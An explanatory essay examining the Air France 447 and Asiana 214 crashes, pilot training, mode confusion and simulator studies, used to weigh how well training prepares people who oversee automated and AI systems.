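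If airlines adopt Level 2 systems, their pilots will oversee AI too, and their record with those systems would be much better evidence about AI oversight than their record with autopilots. So far, the accidents people cite for the ceiling argument all involve conventional automation.

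## Air France 447 and what its crew had been trained for

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Supporters of the ceiling argument can cite the crash as a case where extensive training was not enough. Opponents can reply that nobody had trained the crew for what happened.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA), contains evidence for both views. BEA reconstructed the flight mainly from its two recorders, which a search team recovered from the seabed almost two years after the crash. BEA investigated the accident to improve safety, not to assign blame.

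### From the autopilot's disconnection to the end of the recording

The captain left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. The less experienced co-pilot was flying from the right-hand seat, and the other was monitoring from the left. It was night, and the aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet through a belt of tropical storms.

An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that capture the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked all three of the A330's probes at times. At 2:10:05 the measured speeds dropped so sharply that the autopilot disconnected, and the autothrust followed within seconds. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

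The flight controls also changed. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from reaching that angle. Without reliable airspeed readings, they switched from "normal law" to a form of "alternate law", which lacks this protection and leaves only a stall warning.

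The pilot flying said he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and as he corrected the roll he also pulled the nose up, much harder than is safe at that height. BEA's simulation showed that if he had done nothing, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but kept nearly the same pitch and altitude. Instead it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute.

At high altitude, an aircraft can climb that fast only by giving up speed. Ignoring drag and thrust, an aircraft flying at speed *v*₀ that gains height *h* slows to

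*v* = √(*v*₀² − 2*gh*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 240 metres per second, roughly an airliner's cruising speed, a climb of 3,000 feet reduces the speed to about 200. The A330 lost more than this because drag increased as the wings met the air at a steeper angle.

Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds. He then noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

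Meanwhile, the flight director bars, which show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. Before the failure they had guided the aircraft to hold its cruising altitude. At 2:10:26 they returned in a vertical speed mode with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet a minute, about as fast as the aircraft was already climbing. From 2:10:47 they stayed on for 53 seconds with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot mentioned the new mode.

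The stall warning had sounded twice, for a second or less, just after the autopilot disconnected. At 2:10:51 it came on again for 54 seconds. The flying pilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft rose to about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised.

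The stall warning stopped at about that moment because the measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on. When the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning. BEA thought it was probably already too late to recover by then.

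None of the three pilots identified the stall. The recording ended at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### An automation surprise more than a mode confusion

The crew did not expect the autopilot to disconnect, so the disconnection was an automation surprise. It was not mode confusion, because both pilots knew at once that the autopilot was off. One took over flying, and the other read out that they had lost autothrust and were in alternate law.

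Mistaken beliefs about modes may have contributed later. BEA thought the flying pilot might have followed the flight director bars because he believed they would keep him at his cruising altitude, without realising that their mode had changed. He may also not have understood what alternate law meant, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. He said nothing about these beliefs, so they are inferred from how he flew. A pilot could have made the two most important errors, pulling up into a steep climb and failing to recognise the stall, even in an aircraft without modes.

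An alarm alerted the crew to the failure within a second, but they couldn't correct it, so it counts as a miss in the catch rate. An overseer looking for a wrong credit decision among hundreds has nearly the opposite problem, because no alarm alerts her to the error but she can easily correct it once she finds it. The crash is more relevant to jobs in which a person has to take over by hand when an AI system stops working, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about.

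### What the three pilots had practised

All three pilots had the licences and ratings required for the flight. The checks had also worked as intended in the case of the captain, who failed his first A330 line test in January 2007 and passed a month later after more training. The table gives the hours and training that BEA listed for each pilot.

| Pilot | Total flying hours | Hours on type | Unreliable-airspeed exercise on the A330 | Latest type rating with a stall exercise |
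|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 10,988 | 1,747 | March 2008 | 2001 |
| Monitoring co-pilot | 6,547 | 4,479 | December 2008 | 1998 |
| Flying co-pilot | 2,936 | 807 | February 2009 | 2004 |

The unreliable-airspeed procedure is simple in principle. The crew switches off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, then sets a known nose attitude and thrust. The right combination keeps the aircraft at a safe speed even when the crew can't read the airspeed. In cruise, the nose should be about 5 degrees up, but the pilot flying Air France 447 raised it to 11 degrees within ten seconds.

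Both co-pilots had therefore practised the right procedure within six months of the crash, but only in a climb shortly after take-off. Neither had been trained to follow the procedure, or to fly by hand, at high altitude.

Their stall practice was much older. They had learned to recover from stalls during basic training and had encountered the stall warning again in one or two simulator sessions for their first Airbus rating. Those sessions were at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is larger than in cruise, and the trainees knew the warning was coming. The later A340 and A330 courses covered only the differences from aircraft the pilots already knew. Recurrent training did not include stalls.

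The captain had practised more. BEA's list includes a simulated stall at 33,000 feet for the Airbus A300 rating he earned in 1990, and a 1997 simulator session that combined unreliable airspeed with a study of flight at 35,000 feet. He did not recognise the stall either. This gives the ceiling argument only weak support, because his high-altitude practice was at least 12 years old and he entered the cockpit after the aircraft had stalled, without having seen what led to it.

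Air France's manual gave its pilots 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight. BEA took the climb as a likely sign that the co-pilots had not absorbed this theory well enough, which is a good example of the inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods described.

Some of what pilots learned may have misled them. Theory courses gave high-speed stalls the same weight as the more common low-speed ones, and some documents linked buffet, a shaking of the aircraft, with both flying too fast and approaching a stall. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the A330 buffets only as it nears a stall. The pilot at the controls seems to have thought at one point that the aircraft was going too fast, since he reduced the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. BEA also suggested that he might have held the nose at about 12.5 degrees because he remembered that figure from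 the take-off stall procedure.

If the BEA is right about either, the crash is a counterexample to the assumption that more training never lowers the catch rate, because a pilot who had never learned the 12.5-degree figure could not have used it where it didn't apply.

### Why the simulator exercise did not carry over

Transfer of training is the extent to which people correctly apply their training in a different, real situation. The exercise and the flight had little in common beyond the loss of reliable airspeed.

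| Feature | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb shortly after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Protection against a stall | Working | Lost |
| Warnings and failure messages | None | Autopilot alarm, stall warning and many messages |
| What the pilots expected | A scenario they knew | A routine night cruise |

The BEA thought the crew did not think of the procedure partly because the warnings differed from those in the exercise. Air France taught its pilots to consult a central display of failure messages once they had the aircraft under control. The display showed nothing unusual in the exercise, but over the Atlantic it filled with messages about the consequences of the failure. None identified the cause, even though the computers had already rejected the speed measurements. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have made the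 pilots more afraid of flying too fast.

The exercise also could not teach pilots how being startled would affect their flying or teamwork, because they knew the scenario and had prepared for it. BEA attributed the flying pilot's first hard pull on the controls to surprise and emotional shock, made worse by his lack of practice at that altitude, but it was less sure why he kept pulling.

The BEA doubted that better exercises would fully solve this. Airspeed readings can fail in many ways, with different warnings each time, and the BEA thought it would be difficult or even impossible to reproduce that variety in a simulator. This supports the argument that training has a ceiling, because it suggests that some failures will surprise crews whatever the syllabus. But instructors can at least stop announcing the scenario, and researchers have tested whether that helps.

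The failure over the Atlantic was foreseeable. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and the closely related A340s. All nine happened in cruise, and in seven the crew mentioned a stall warning. The airline had introduced its exercise because of earlier incidents on a smaller Airbus, and both Air France and Airbus considered a failure near the ground the most critical case. Training for that case was defensible, but it meant that pilots practised a different version of the failure from the one their colleagues kept meeting. This is strong evidence that the training was missing.

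The instructions were unclear too. Pilots were to carry out the emergency actions from memory only if the false speeds dangerously affected the flight. When Air France asked about the procedure in September 2008, Airbus replied that these actions were for when safety was compromised, and that it was not compromised in cruise. A crew that knew the procedure well could still have concluded that the memory actions did not apply.

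### Earlier crews who did not use the procedure either

The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s of five airlines lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. It found no sign that any of the crews had applied the unreliable airspeed procedure or its memory items. Four crews did not correctly identify the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine cases.

Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits of speed and angle. The pilots concentrated on flying, and either held a normal cruise attitude or descended to gain margin. Apart from five deliberate descents, they kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

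The catch rate for these crews therefore depends entirely on what counts as a catch. With Air France 447 added, it could be either of these:

procedure applied: 0 of 14 = 0%

aircraft kept within safe limits: 13 of 14 ≈ 93%

The sample is too small and selective for either figure to serve as a general rate. BEA could study only cases with enough data. It left out a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM because it had no crew report. On that flight, both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, and the crew then made violent corrections for four minutes. After the crash, Air France searched its flight data and found six more incidents that crews had not reported through the safety system.

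General flying skill was enough in all 13 cases, which counts in favor of pilot training, but no crew used the specific procedure the airlines were relying on. Some crews found it hard to choose a procedure among so many warnings. Others were sure their airspeed was wrong, so they thought a procedure whose French title refers to "doubtful" airspeed did not apply.

The good outcomes also hid the problem. Air France interviewed most of the pilots who had reported incidents and concluded in autumn 2008 that there was no immediate danger. Airbus and the authorities also considered the risk under control, because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. They worked on the probes but did not notice that crews were not using the procedure. Holbrook and colleagues warned against mistaking good outcomes for good behaviour in this way.

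BEA thought that any crew would have been surprised, and that other crews would probably also have ignored the first brief stall warnings and failed to use the procedure. It did not say that they would probably have made the long pull on the controls that followed. The accident combined several common failures with a reaction that seems to have been much rarer.

### Nobody could tell whether the training was adequate

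When authorities certify an aircraft, they assume that its pilots have ordinary skills and have completed an appropriate training programme. The BEA found that no method existed for defining an appropriate programme or verifying that a programme qualified as one. The experts who evaluated the A330 during certification had not called for specific training in this failure, and even if they had, airlines would not have had to follow the advice.

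The French regulator mainly checked whether Air France complied with the rules. It carried out about 80 inspections a year for the airline's 350,000 flights, and crews who knew they were being watched generally did what the inspector expected. An internal Air France commission was more critical in 2006, finding that some long-haul pilots had weak flying skills and that crews had trouble understanding their situation when systems failed. The airline restructured its courses in response, but did not add practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

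Both sides of the debate have overlooked BEA's finding, which means that nobody knew how well training had prepared pilots for a given failure. The ceiling argument starts from the claim that pilots are extensively trained, which is true in terms of hours and checks but does not establish how prepared they were. Supporters of training cannot cite passed checks as proof of readiness either, since all three Air France 447 pilots had passed theirs. An employer that keeps only attendance records for its AI overseers knows even less about how prepared they are.

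### Training that failed and training that was missing

Both co-pilots of Air France 447 had recently done the unreliable-airspeed exercise, but it did not help them. Their training lacked practice in flying by hand at high altitude and regular practice with stalls. Poor displays and an intermittent warning also made the crew's task harder in ways that no syllabus could fully make up for.

The crash is weaker evidence of a limit on what training can do than the co-pilots' flying hours suggest. They had 9,483 hours between them, but each had practised only once on the A330 for the kind of failure they faced, and that was near the ground. Each had last practised a stall at least about five years earlier. Neither had extensive training in high-altitude failures, so the crash doesn't show what such training would have achieved.

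The accident is a more direct warning about light training. A short course that shows AI overseers a few prepared errors, when they know errors are coming, resembles the exercise that failed to carry over after four months in one case and six in the other. This is only one crew, and they had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the long stall warning, whereas many overseers can take as long as they need. But extra time would not help an overseer who did not connect the problem with anything she had practised.

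### Changes to training, displays and probes

BEA's recommendations covered both the crew and the aircraft. In slides presenting its findings, BEA (2012) listed several factors that explained the accident, including the lack of high-altitude training, the lack of a clear display of the airspeed problem, and weaknesses in how everyone involved learned from earlier incidents.

The BEA, the French agency that investigated the crash, issued ten recommendations in July 2011. Three dealt with training in manual flying and with the role of the pilot who relieves the captain, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011). The final report added 25 more (DW, *Pilot error, sensors blamed*, 2012). According to Werfelman's *Expect the Unexpected* (2012), the training proposals aimed to help crews recognise and safely handle unusual and unexpected events. Stall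 practice has since become compulsory for airline pilots in the United States.

BEA asked regulators to consider requiring a cockpit instrument that shows the angle at which the wings meet the air. The A330's computers measured this angle but did not display it directly, so the pilots had to infer a stall from other signs. Flying's *The Final Chapter* adds that BEA wanted clearer failure indications and a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds. BEA also questioned whether flight director bars should reappear automatically after a failure. The autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot re-engages them. If the bars had done the same, they could not have encouraged the flying pilot to keep the nose up.

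The simplest remedy was to stop the probes from icing. On 27 April 2009, Air France decided to replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s with a newer model. The first batch arrived six days before the crash, and mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May. The aircraft that crashed still had the old probes. AVweb quotes BEA's finding that EASA had reviewed earlier icing events and decided not to make the change mandatory. By July 2011, Air France had replaced the probes on both fleets, according to Fox News' *Pilot errors outlined in 2009 Air France crash*.

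Better probes protect every flight, whoever is flying, which no training course can do. But Airbus had told Air France that no solution would completely remove the risk of icing. Bainbridge's argument implies that with better probes, crews would depend even more on their training when icing did occur.

### The 2023 acquittal and the 2026 conviction

The French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, but it went to trial, and in 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. The court found that the companies had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*.

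On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies, held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. She called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen" and said that the companies could have avoided it if they had understood how serious the probe failures were.

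The court found Air France guilty of failing to train its pilots to deal with iced Pitot probes and of not informing crews well enough, according to Thestival's *Καταδίκη σε δεύτερο βαθμό των Air France και Airbus για την συντριβή*, a Greek news report. The court also found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the probe failures were and had not done what was needed to warn airlines urgently. Both companies deny this.

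The ruling supports the view that the training was missing, but the court was judging what Air France owed its pilots and passengers. The ruling does not establish how many crews would have saved the aircraft with proper training, and the ceiling argument depends on that number. BEA, which had many of the same facts, thought that training could have helped considerably but could not have fully reproduced the situation.

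Almost 17 years after the crash, the court also declined to make the pilots what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* contrasts the broad chain of causes the court found with BEA's focus on the pilots' actions, and reports that analysts did not expect the verdict to change regulators' views.

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus (2026) argued that the verdict contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial, though the prosecutors had since changed their minds and asked for a conviction. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that there could be another full retrial if the court found fault with the verdict.

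## Asiana 214 and what its crew had been taught about the autothrottle

Asiana Airlines flight 214 is a clearer case of mode confusion than Air France 447, which crashed four years earlier. The Asiana pilots spent about a minute of their final approach believing that the autothrottle was controlling their speed when it had stopped doing so, whereas the Air France pilots knew at once that their autopilot was off.

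Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 flying from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, in good weather. Three of the 307 people aboard died and 49 were seriously injured. A captain still training on the 777 was flying from the left seat. An instructor captain was monitoring from the right seat, and a relief first officer was observing from behind them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). Albright's *Case Study* reproduces the parts of that report that give the recorded times, heights and speeds.

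### How the autothrottle came to be in HOLD

In the 777's "speed" mode, the autothrottle holds the chosen speed by moving the thrust levers. In "flight level change" mode, the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle sets the thrust to climb or descend to the altitude set on the panel.

During a normal descent in flight level change mode, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to idle and enters a mode called HOLD. HOLD cuts power to the motors that move the levers, so the levers stay where they are. This is reasonable while the autopilot is on, because the autopilot controls the speed. But if the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand, only the pilot controls the speed, even though the autothrottle is still on.

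HOLD also engages if a pilot moves the levers by hand against the autothrottle in flight level change. On Asiana 214 it happened in four steps:

1. The flying pilot set 3,000 feet on the panel, the altitude the aircraft would climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing.
2. At about 1,550 feet, he selected flight level change, apparently to descend faster. Because 3,000 feet was above the aircraft, the automation began a climb. The nose rose and the thrust levers moved forward.
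3. About three seconds later, he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD.
4. He pushed the nose down and continued the descent by hand, with the engines at idle.

He noticed the unwanted climb and stopped it within seconds, which would count as a catch in a tally of automation surprises. But his correction created the second problem, which nobody noticed.

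The autothrottle's label on each pilot's screen changed from THR to HOLD, with a green box around it for ten seconds. During those seconds, the crew set the approach speed and began switching off the flight directors. None of the three men remembered seeing the new label. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the NTSB did not find this surprising, because research shows that pilots often overlook mode changes, especially unexpected ones.

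### Why automatic engagement did not protect the crew

The flying pilot believed that the autothrottle would go back to controlling speed as soon as he let go of the levers. As a backup, he expected the 777 autothrottle's automatic engagement feature, which pilots call "wake-up", to add thrust if the aircraft got too slow.

That feature does not work in HOLD. Informa Markets points out the paradox that an autothrottle still connected and in HOLD will not wake up at low speed, even though a disconnected one will. A pilot could reasonably assume that an autothrottle left on offers at least as much protection as one that has been disconnected.

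His earlier experience as a captain on the Airbus A320 may have contributed to the mistake. He told investigators he thought the 777's protection resembled the A320's "alpha floor", which applies full thrust when the aircraft nears a stall. He had correctly learned how one aircraft worked and applied that knowledge to a different one, which is another counterexample to the ceiling argument's assumption that more training never lowers the catch rate.

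The autothrottle could have left HOLD in several ways, including the selection of a new autopilot pitch mode. This had happened earlier on the same approach, when the flying pilot selected a vertical speed and the autothrottle returned to speed mode by itself. Nothing went wrong, and an experience like that could easily strengthen the belief that the autothrottle is always working.

The crew also nearly reset the autothrottle by accident. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors returns the autothrottle to speed mode. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both off on a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on, but the instructor switched off only the flying pilot's. If both had been off together, even for a moment, the autothrottle would have held the approach speed of 137 knots. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this technique, according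 to NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation.

### From 14 miles out to the seawall

The approach began to go wrong well before the autothrottle entered HOLD. At 11:23:17, about 14 nautical miles from the runway, a controller told the crew to slow to 180 knots and hold that speed until five miles from the airport. The flying pilot set the lower speed while the autopilot was in flight level change mode, so the autopilot raised the nose to slow the plane, which made the descent shallower. The radio beam that normally gives vertical guidance to the runway was out of service, and he was slow to notice that the plane was drifting above the proper path.

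He then chose a descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute, which was too slow to get back down to the glidepath. At the five-mile point, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. Test pilots later started from that position in a simulator and could not stabilise the approach by 500 feet without breaking Asiana's limits on descent rate.

The table follows the rest of the approach. Heights from 1,000 feet down are above the surface.

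| Time | Seconds to impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | 84 | 1,550 | 172 | Flight level change selected |
| 11:26:33 | 77 | 1,300–1,500 | 165–169 | Levers at idle, autothrottle in HOLD |
| 11:26:55 | 55 | 1,000 | 151 | Descending at 1,500 feet a minute |
| 11:27:15 | 35 | 500 | 137 | On target speed, engines still at idle |
| 11:27:24 | 26 | 331 | 130 | Slightly below the proper path |
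| 11:27:31 | 19 | 219 | 122 | Runway lights show the aircraft far too low |
| 11:27:39 | 11 | 124 | 114 | Low-speed caution sounds |
| 11:27:43 | 7 | 90 | 110 | Instructor pushes the levers forward |
| 11:27:47 | 3 | 39 | 103 | Lowest speed, stall warning active |
| 11:27:50 | 0 | 0 | 106 | Aircraft hits the seawall |

For the first 40 seconds, HOLD caused no visible problem because the crew wanted to slow down. At 500 feet the airspeed was exactly right, so checking it would have revealed nothing wrong, but the engines were turning at 24 per cent of their reference speed when they should have been at about 56. The aircraft was also descending too fast. Under Asiana's rules the crew should have gone around, but they continued, as most crews do on unstabilised approaches.

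The flying pilot then raised the nose to stay on the path. A descending aircraft gains speed from gravity at a rate of

*g* × (rate of descent ÷ airspeed).

At 137 knots, reducing the descent from 1,200 to 700 feet a minute cuts the speed gained from losing height by about 0.7 knots a second. An autothrottle in speed mode would have added thrust to compensate, but Asiana 214's left the thrust levers at idle. The speed fell by about one knot a second for the next half minute.

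He had another reason to pull up. A row of lights beside the runway shows pilots more red lights the lower they are, and he told investigators he was afraid that four red lights would make him fail his training flight. Because he was being assessed, he may have paid more attention to the lights and less to his speed.

The instructor recalled noticing the low speed at about 200 feet, 18 seconds before impact, and suspecting that the autothrottle was not working. Simulator tests showed that a go-around begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have kept the aircraft off the ground. He had about seven seconds to act, but he pushed the levers forward four seconds too late. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports the investigators' view that each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting a go-around.

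The low-speed caution sounded at almost the last moment when the crew could still have avoided the crash. Its designers meant it to prevent stalls in cruise, where pilots have far more height and time to recover. A caution set to sound at 132 knots, the reference landing speed, would have given the crew 16 more seconds.

### What the two captains had learned

The pilot flying had 9,684 flight hours, only 33.5 of them on the 777. (News reports, such as UPI's *NTSB* (2013), gave his 777 hours as 43.) He began his 777 course on 25 March 2013 and by the end of May had finished ground school, simulator training and simulated airline flights. He began flying with passengers under an instructor's supervision on 16 June. He had completed eight of the 20 supervised flights that Korean rules required.

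Every approach on those eight flights had used radio guidance down to the runway. At San Francisco he attempted his first visual approach without it in a real 777, which he said he found stressful. He had practised visual approaches in the simulator, but the NTSB found that the exercises were unlike the long, straight-in approach he had to fly that day. Like the Air France crew in their airspeed exercise, he had practised a different version of the task. Asiana later added straight-in visual approaches to its syllabus.

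Asiana's formal training did not cover the gap in low-speed protection. The airline's 777 chief pilot confirmed this to investigators, but said that Boeing's operating manual contained the information and that he thought his pilots knew it. According to Informa Markets, the simulator course did include a demonstration of the autothrottle engaging automatically at low speed. The demonstration impressed the flying pilot, but he had not been shown when the protection would not work.

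He may nevertheless have heard about the exception. A ground school instructor said that an autothrottle in HOLD had failed to re-engage when he was flying, and that he had warned the flying pilot's class about it (Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214*). UPI reported that two classmates remembered the warning. Boeing had designed the system to behave this way, but the instructor called it an "anomaly", which a student could easily take to mean a rare fault.

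Investigators asked the flying pilot, who had passed every stage of Asiana's programme so far, how confident he was in his understanding of the automation. He said he had followed the programme but felt he needed to study more.

The instructor had much more experience on the 777, which accounted for 3,208 of his 12,307 flight hours. But he had qualified as an instructor only on 12 June, and this was his first flight in that role. His training had not included supervising a trainee on a real flight while a senior instructor watched. The NTSB found that the teaching role also blurred the usual division of work, with the instructor starting more actions himself and the trainee deferring to him.

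### Other pilots who misunderstood the same logic

Investigators asked four other Asiana instructors what would happen to the autothrottle if a pilot pulled the levers back after selecting flight level change under similar conditions. Two answered correctly, one did not know, and one thought it would stay in speed mode and push the levers forward again. Each of the four supervised pilots new to the 777. An outside instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots in the simulator since 2006 said he did not learn until Boeing updated its manual in 2012 that HOLD gave no low-speed protection.

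Pilots outside Asiana were also confused by the autothrottle. In 2010, an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed when the autothrottle of a Boeing 787, which uses essentially the same logic as the 777's, failed to maintain speed in HOLD. His concern also reached European regulators, and Boeing added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB member who dissented from part of the report, wrote that nothing was done for the 777, though the simulator instructor's account suggests that Boeing did revise its manual to some extent. The head of 777 training at a very large airline told Sumwalt that, before the crash, this behaviour was "not well understood at all" by pilots.

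AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) describes the problem as well known among 777 pilots, who call it the "FLCH trap" after the abbreviation for flight level change. Nobody surveyed 777 pilots as a group, so the share who understood HOLD is unknown. But even instructors and a test pilot got it wrong, so the flying pilot's error can't be explained by his being a poor student.

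### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB identified four failures as the probable cause. The crew mismanaged the descent, the flying pilot unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, the crew did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and they started the go-around too late. Only the second is a mode error. If the crew had avoided any one of the other three, the aircraft would probably have landed safely or climbed away.

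NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the board's summary of the case, lists five contributing factors:

- the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately, making mode errors more likely;
- the crew's non-standard communication about the automation;
- the flying pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches;
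- the instructor's inadequate supervision;
- fatigue.

The first factor combines two claims, that the system was too complex and that it was badly explained. Better manuals and courses might be enough to fix a bad explanation, but if the system was too complex, Boeing should simplify it. The board thought that both a simpler design and better training could reduce this type of error, but it did not estimate how much each would help.

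### Boeing's and Asiana's answers

Before the report came out, Boeing told the NTSB that the pilots were solely to blame and that the autothrottle had worked properly (Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014)). Afterwards, Boeing repeated that all the aircraft's systems had "performed as designed". It said pilots had used the automation on several models for more than 200 million flight hours and 55 million safe landings, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

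As Wings Magazine explained, the board criticized the autothrottle's design because it could leave pilots unsure whether the system was controlling their speed. The board had not claimed that the autothrottle malfunctioned. Boeing's landing figures show that the combination seldom ends in a crash, but they don't refute the criticism of the design, because they include every flight on which the autothrottle never entered HOLD near the ground.

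Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed and should have gone around. But according to KQED, it argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep them flying fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so in HOLD. AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that the airline also said the cockpit gave "inadequate" warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining speed.

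Both companies had a financial interest in their accounts. Asiana's account is harder to reconcile with its conduct, since one of its instructors had encountered the problem himself and was warning his students about it. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, said that Asiana didn't change its manuals or ask Boeing about the problem.

### The recommendations and what followed

The NTSB issued 27 recommendations: 14 on firefighting, emergency response and injuries, and 13 on pilots and automation. The table draws on the board's letters to the FAA (NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014)) and to Asiana (NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014)), and on AirlineReporter's summary of the two recommendations addressed to Boeing.

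| Kind | To the FAA | To Asiana | To Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Require better 777 training on autothrottle modes; show pilots when low-speed protection does not work; convene experts to find the best ways of teaching automation | Reinforce callouts of mode selections; have senior instructors observe new ones; allow more manual flying | None |
| Documentation | Included in the training items | Tell pilots to switch off both flight directors on a visual approach if they are not following them | Warn about this sequence in the manual |
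| Design | Review how the 777 controls airspeed, and use the results to make automation more intuitive; set requirements for low-energy alerts | None | Develop a low-speed warning suited to each phase of flight |

The board can only recommend changes, so the results depended on the recipients. Asiana announced a safety overhaul in late 2013, before the board made its recommendations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014). It is unclear whether the airline carried out all four recommendations addressed to it, or how far Boeing and the FAA acted on theirs. The FAA's 2022 guidance on manual flying and the use of automation covers some of what the board wanted the expert panel to examine, but it applies to airliners generally and does not change the 777's autothrottle.

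Showing pilots when the protection does not work is the easiest of these ideas to carry out, because it extends a simulator exercise that already existed. It is also probably the most useful for anyone designing a course for AI overseers. An employer that shows its staff an AI system flagging its own doubtful answers could also show them a wrong answer that the system does not flag.

### Training that failed, or training that left out the relevant fact?

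The second reading fits the mode error better. The flying pilot had spent two months in 777 ground school and simulators, but the curriculum left out the fact he most needed. In the simulator, he had seen the rule without its exception. We can therefore learn little from his case about how pilots perform after they have been properly taught about HOLD.

But if his classmates remembered correctly, a teacher had mentioned the exception about three months before the crash. This may not have helped because it remained what Sarter and Woods call "inert knowledge", or because the word "anomaly" was misleading. Either way, a passing remark in class was not enough, which is a bad sign for AI courses that mostly tell people about a system's weaknesses.

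The best support the accident gives the ceiling argument is the crew's slowness to notice the low airspeed, because their training had covered airspeed. The two captains had almost 22,000 flying hours between them, and the speed was on the screen in front of each. Yet Rosenkrans reports that the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice it was low, and the flying pilot at least 24. William Bramble, another of the NTSB's investigators, said that people monitor automated functions less when their manual workload rises, and that this is hard to eliminate through practice and training.

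Even so, the two failures were connected. According to Bramble, the pilots looked at the airspeed less because they believed the autothrottle was controlling it. A crew who knew what HOLD meant might have watched the speed more closely, or might still have missed the label while tired and busy with the flaps. We can't tell which from this accident, because no one on that flight deck had been properly taught about HOLD.

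## How trained pilots handle surprises in the simulator, and whether better training helps

In a simulator, researchers can give many pilots the same failure, train some of them differently beforehand, and count how many deal with it. This comes close to repeating the Asiana approach with a crew that understands HOLD better, which the investigators could not do. Because the researchers know how many failures they presented, they can also calculate a catch rate, which the accident record cannot provide.

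The rates are also biased. Pilots in an experiment expect trouble, so they are probably more alert than on a routine flight, but researchers also tend to choose awkward failures. Pilots who volunteer may be unusually good. *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?* (Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert) describes an earlier experiment in which an airline asked for volunteers and then ordered other pilots, chosen at random, to take part. The volunteers were among the best performers.

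Several experiments put a member of the research team in the second seat. These experiments probably understate what a real crew can do, but they are a fairer comparison for an AI overseer who works alone.

### Looking at a mode label and understanding it

Sarter and Woods attributed the difficulties of the twenty pilots in their simulated flight to both faulty knowledge and poor displays. But to an observer, a pilot who never looks at a mode label looks much like one who reads it and draws the wrong conclusion.

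Sarter and researchers from NASA and Boeing later used eye tracking to tell these pilots apart. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers built in events that required close attention to the automation, recorded where the pilots looked, and tested their knowledge of the automation afterwards.

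The pilots looked at speed, altitude and other basic readings far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often did not notice when the automation changed mode by itself. In other cases they looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

Watching the speed is sensible because a wrong mode usually affects it eventually, but on Asiana 214 the effect appeared too late to prevent the crash.

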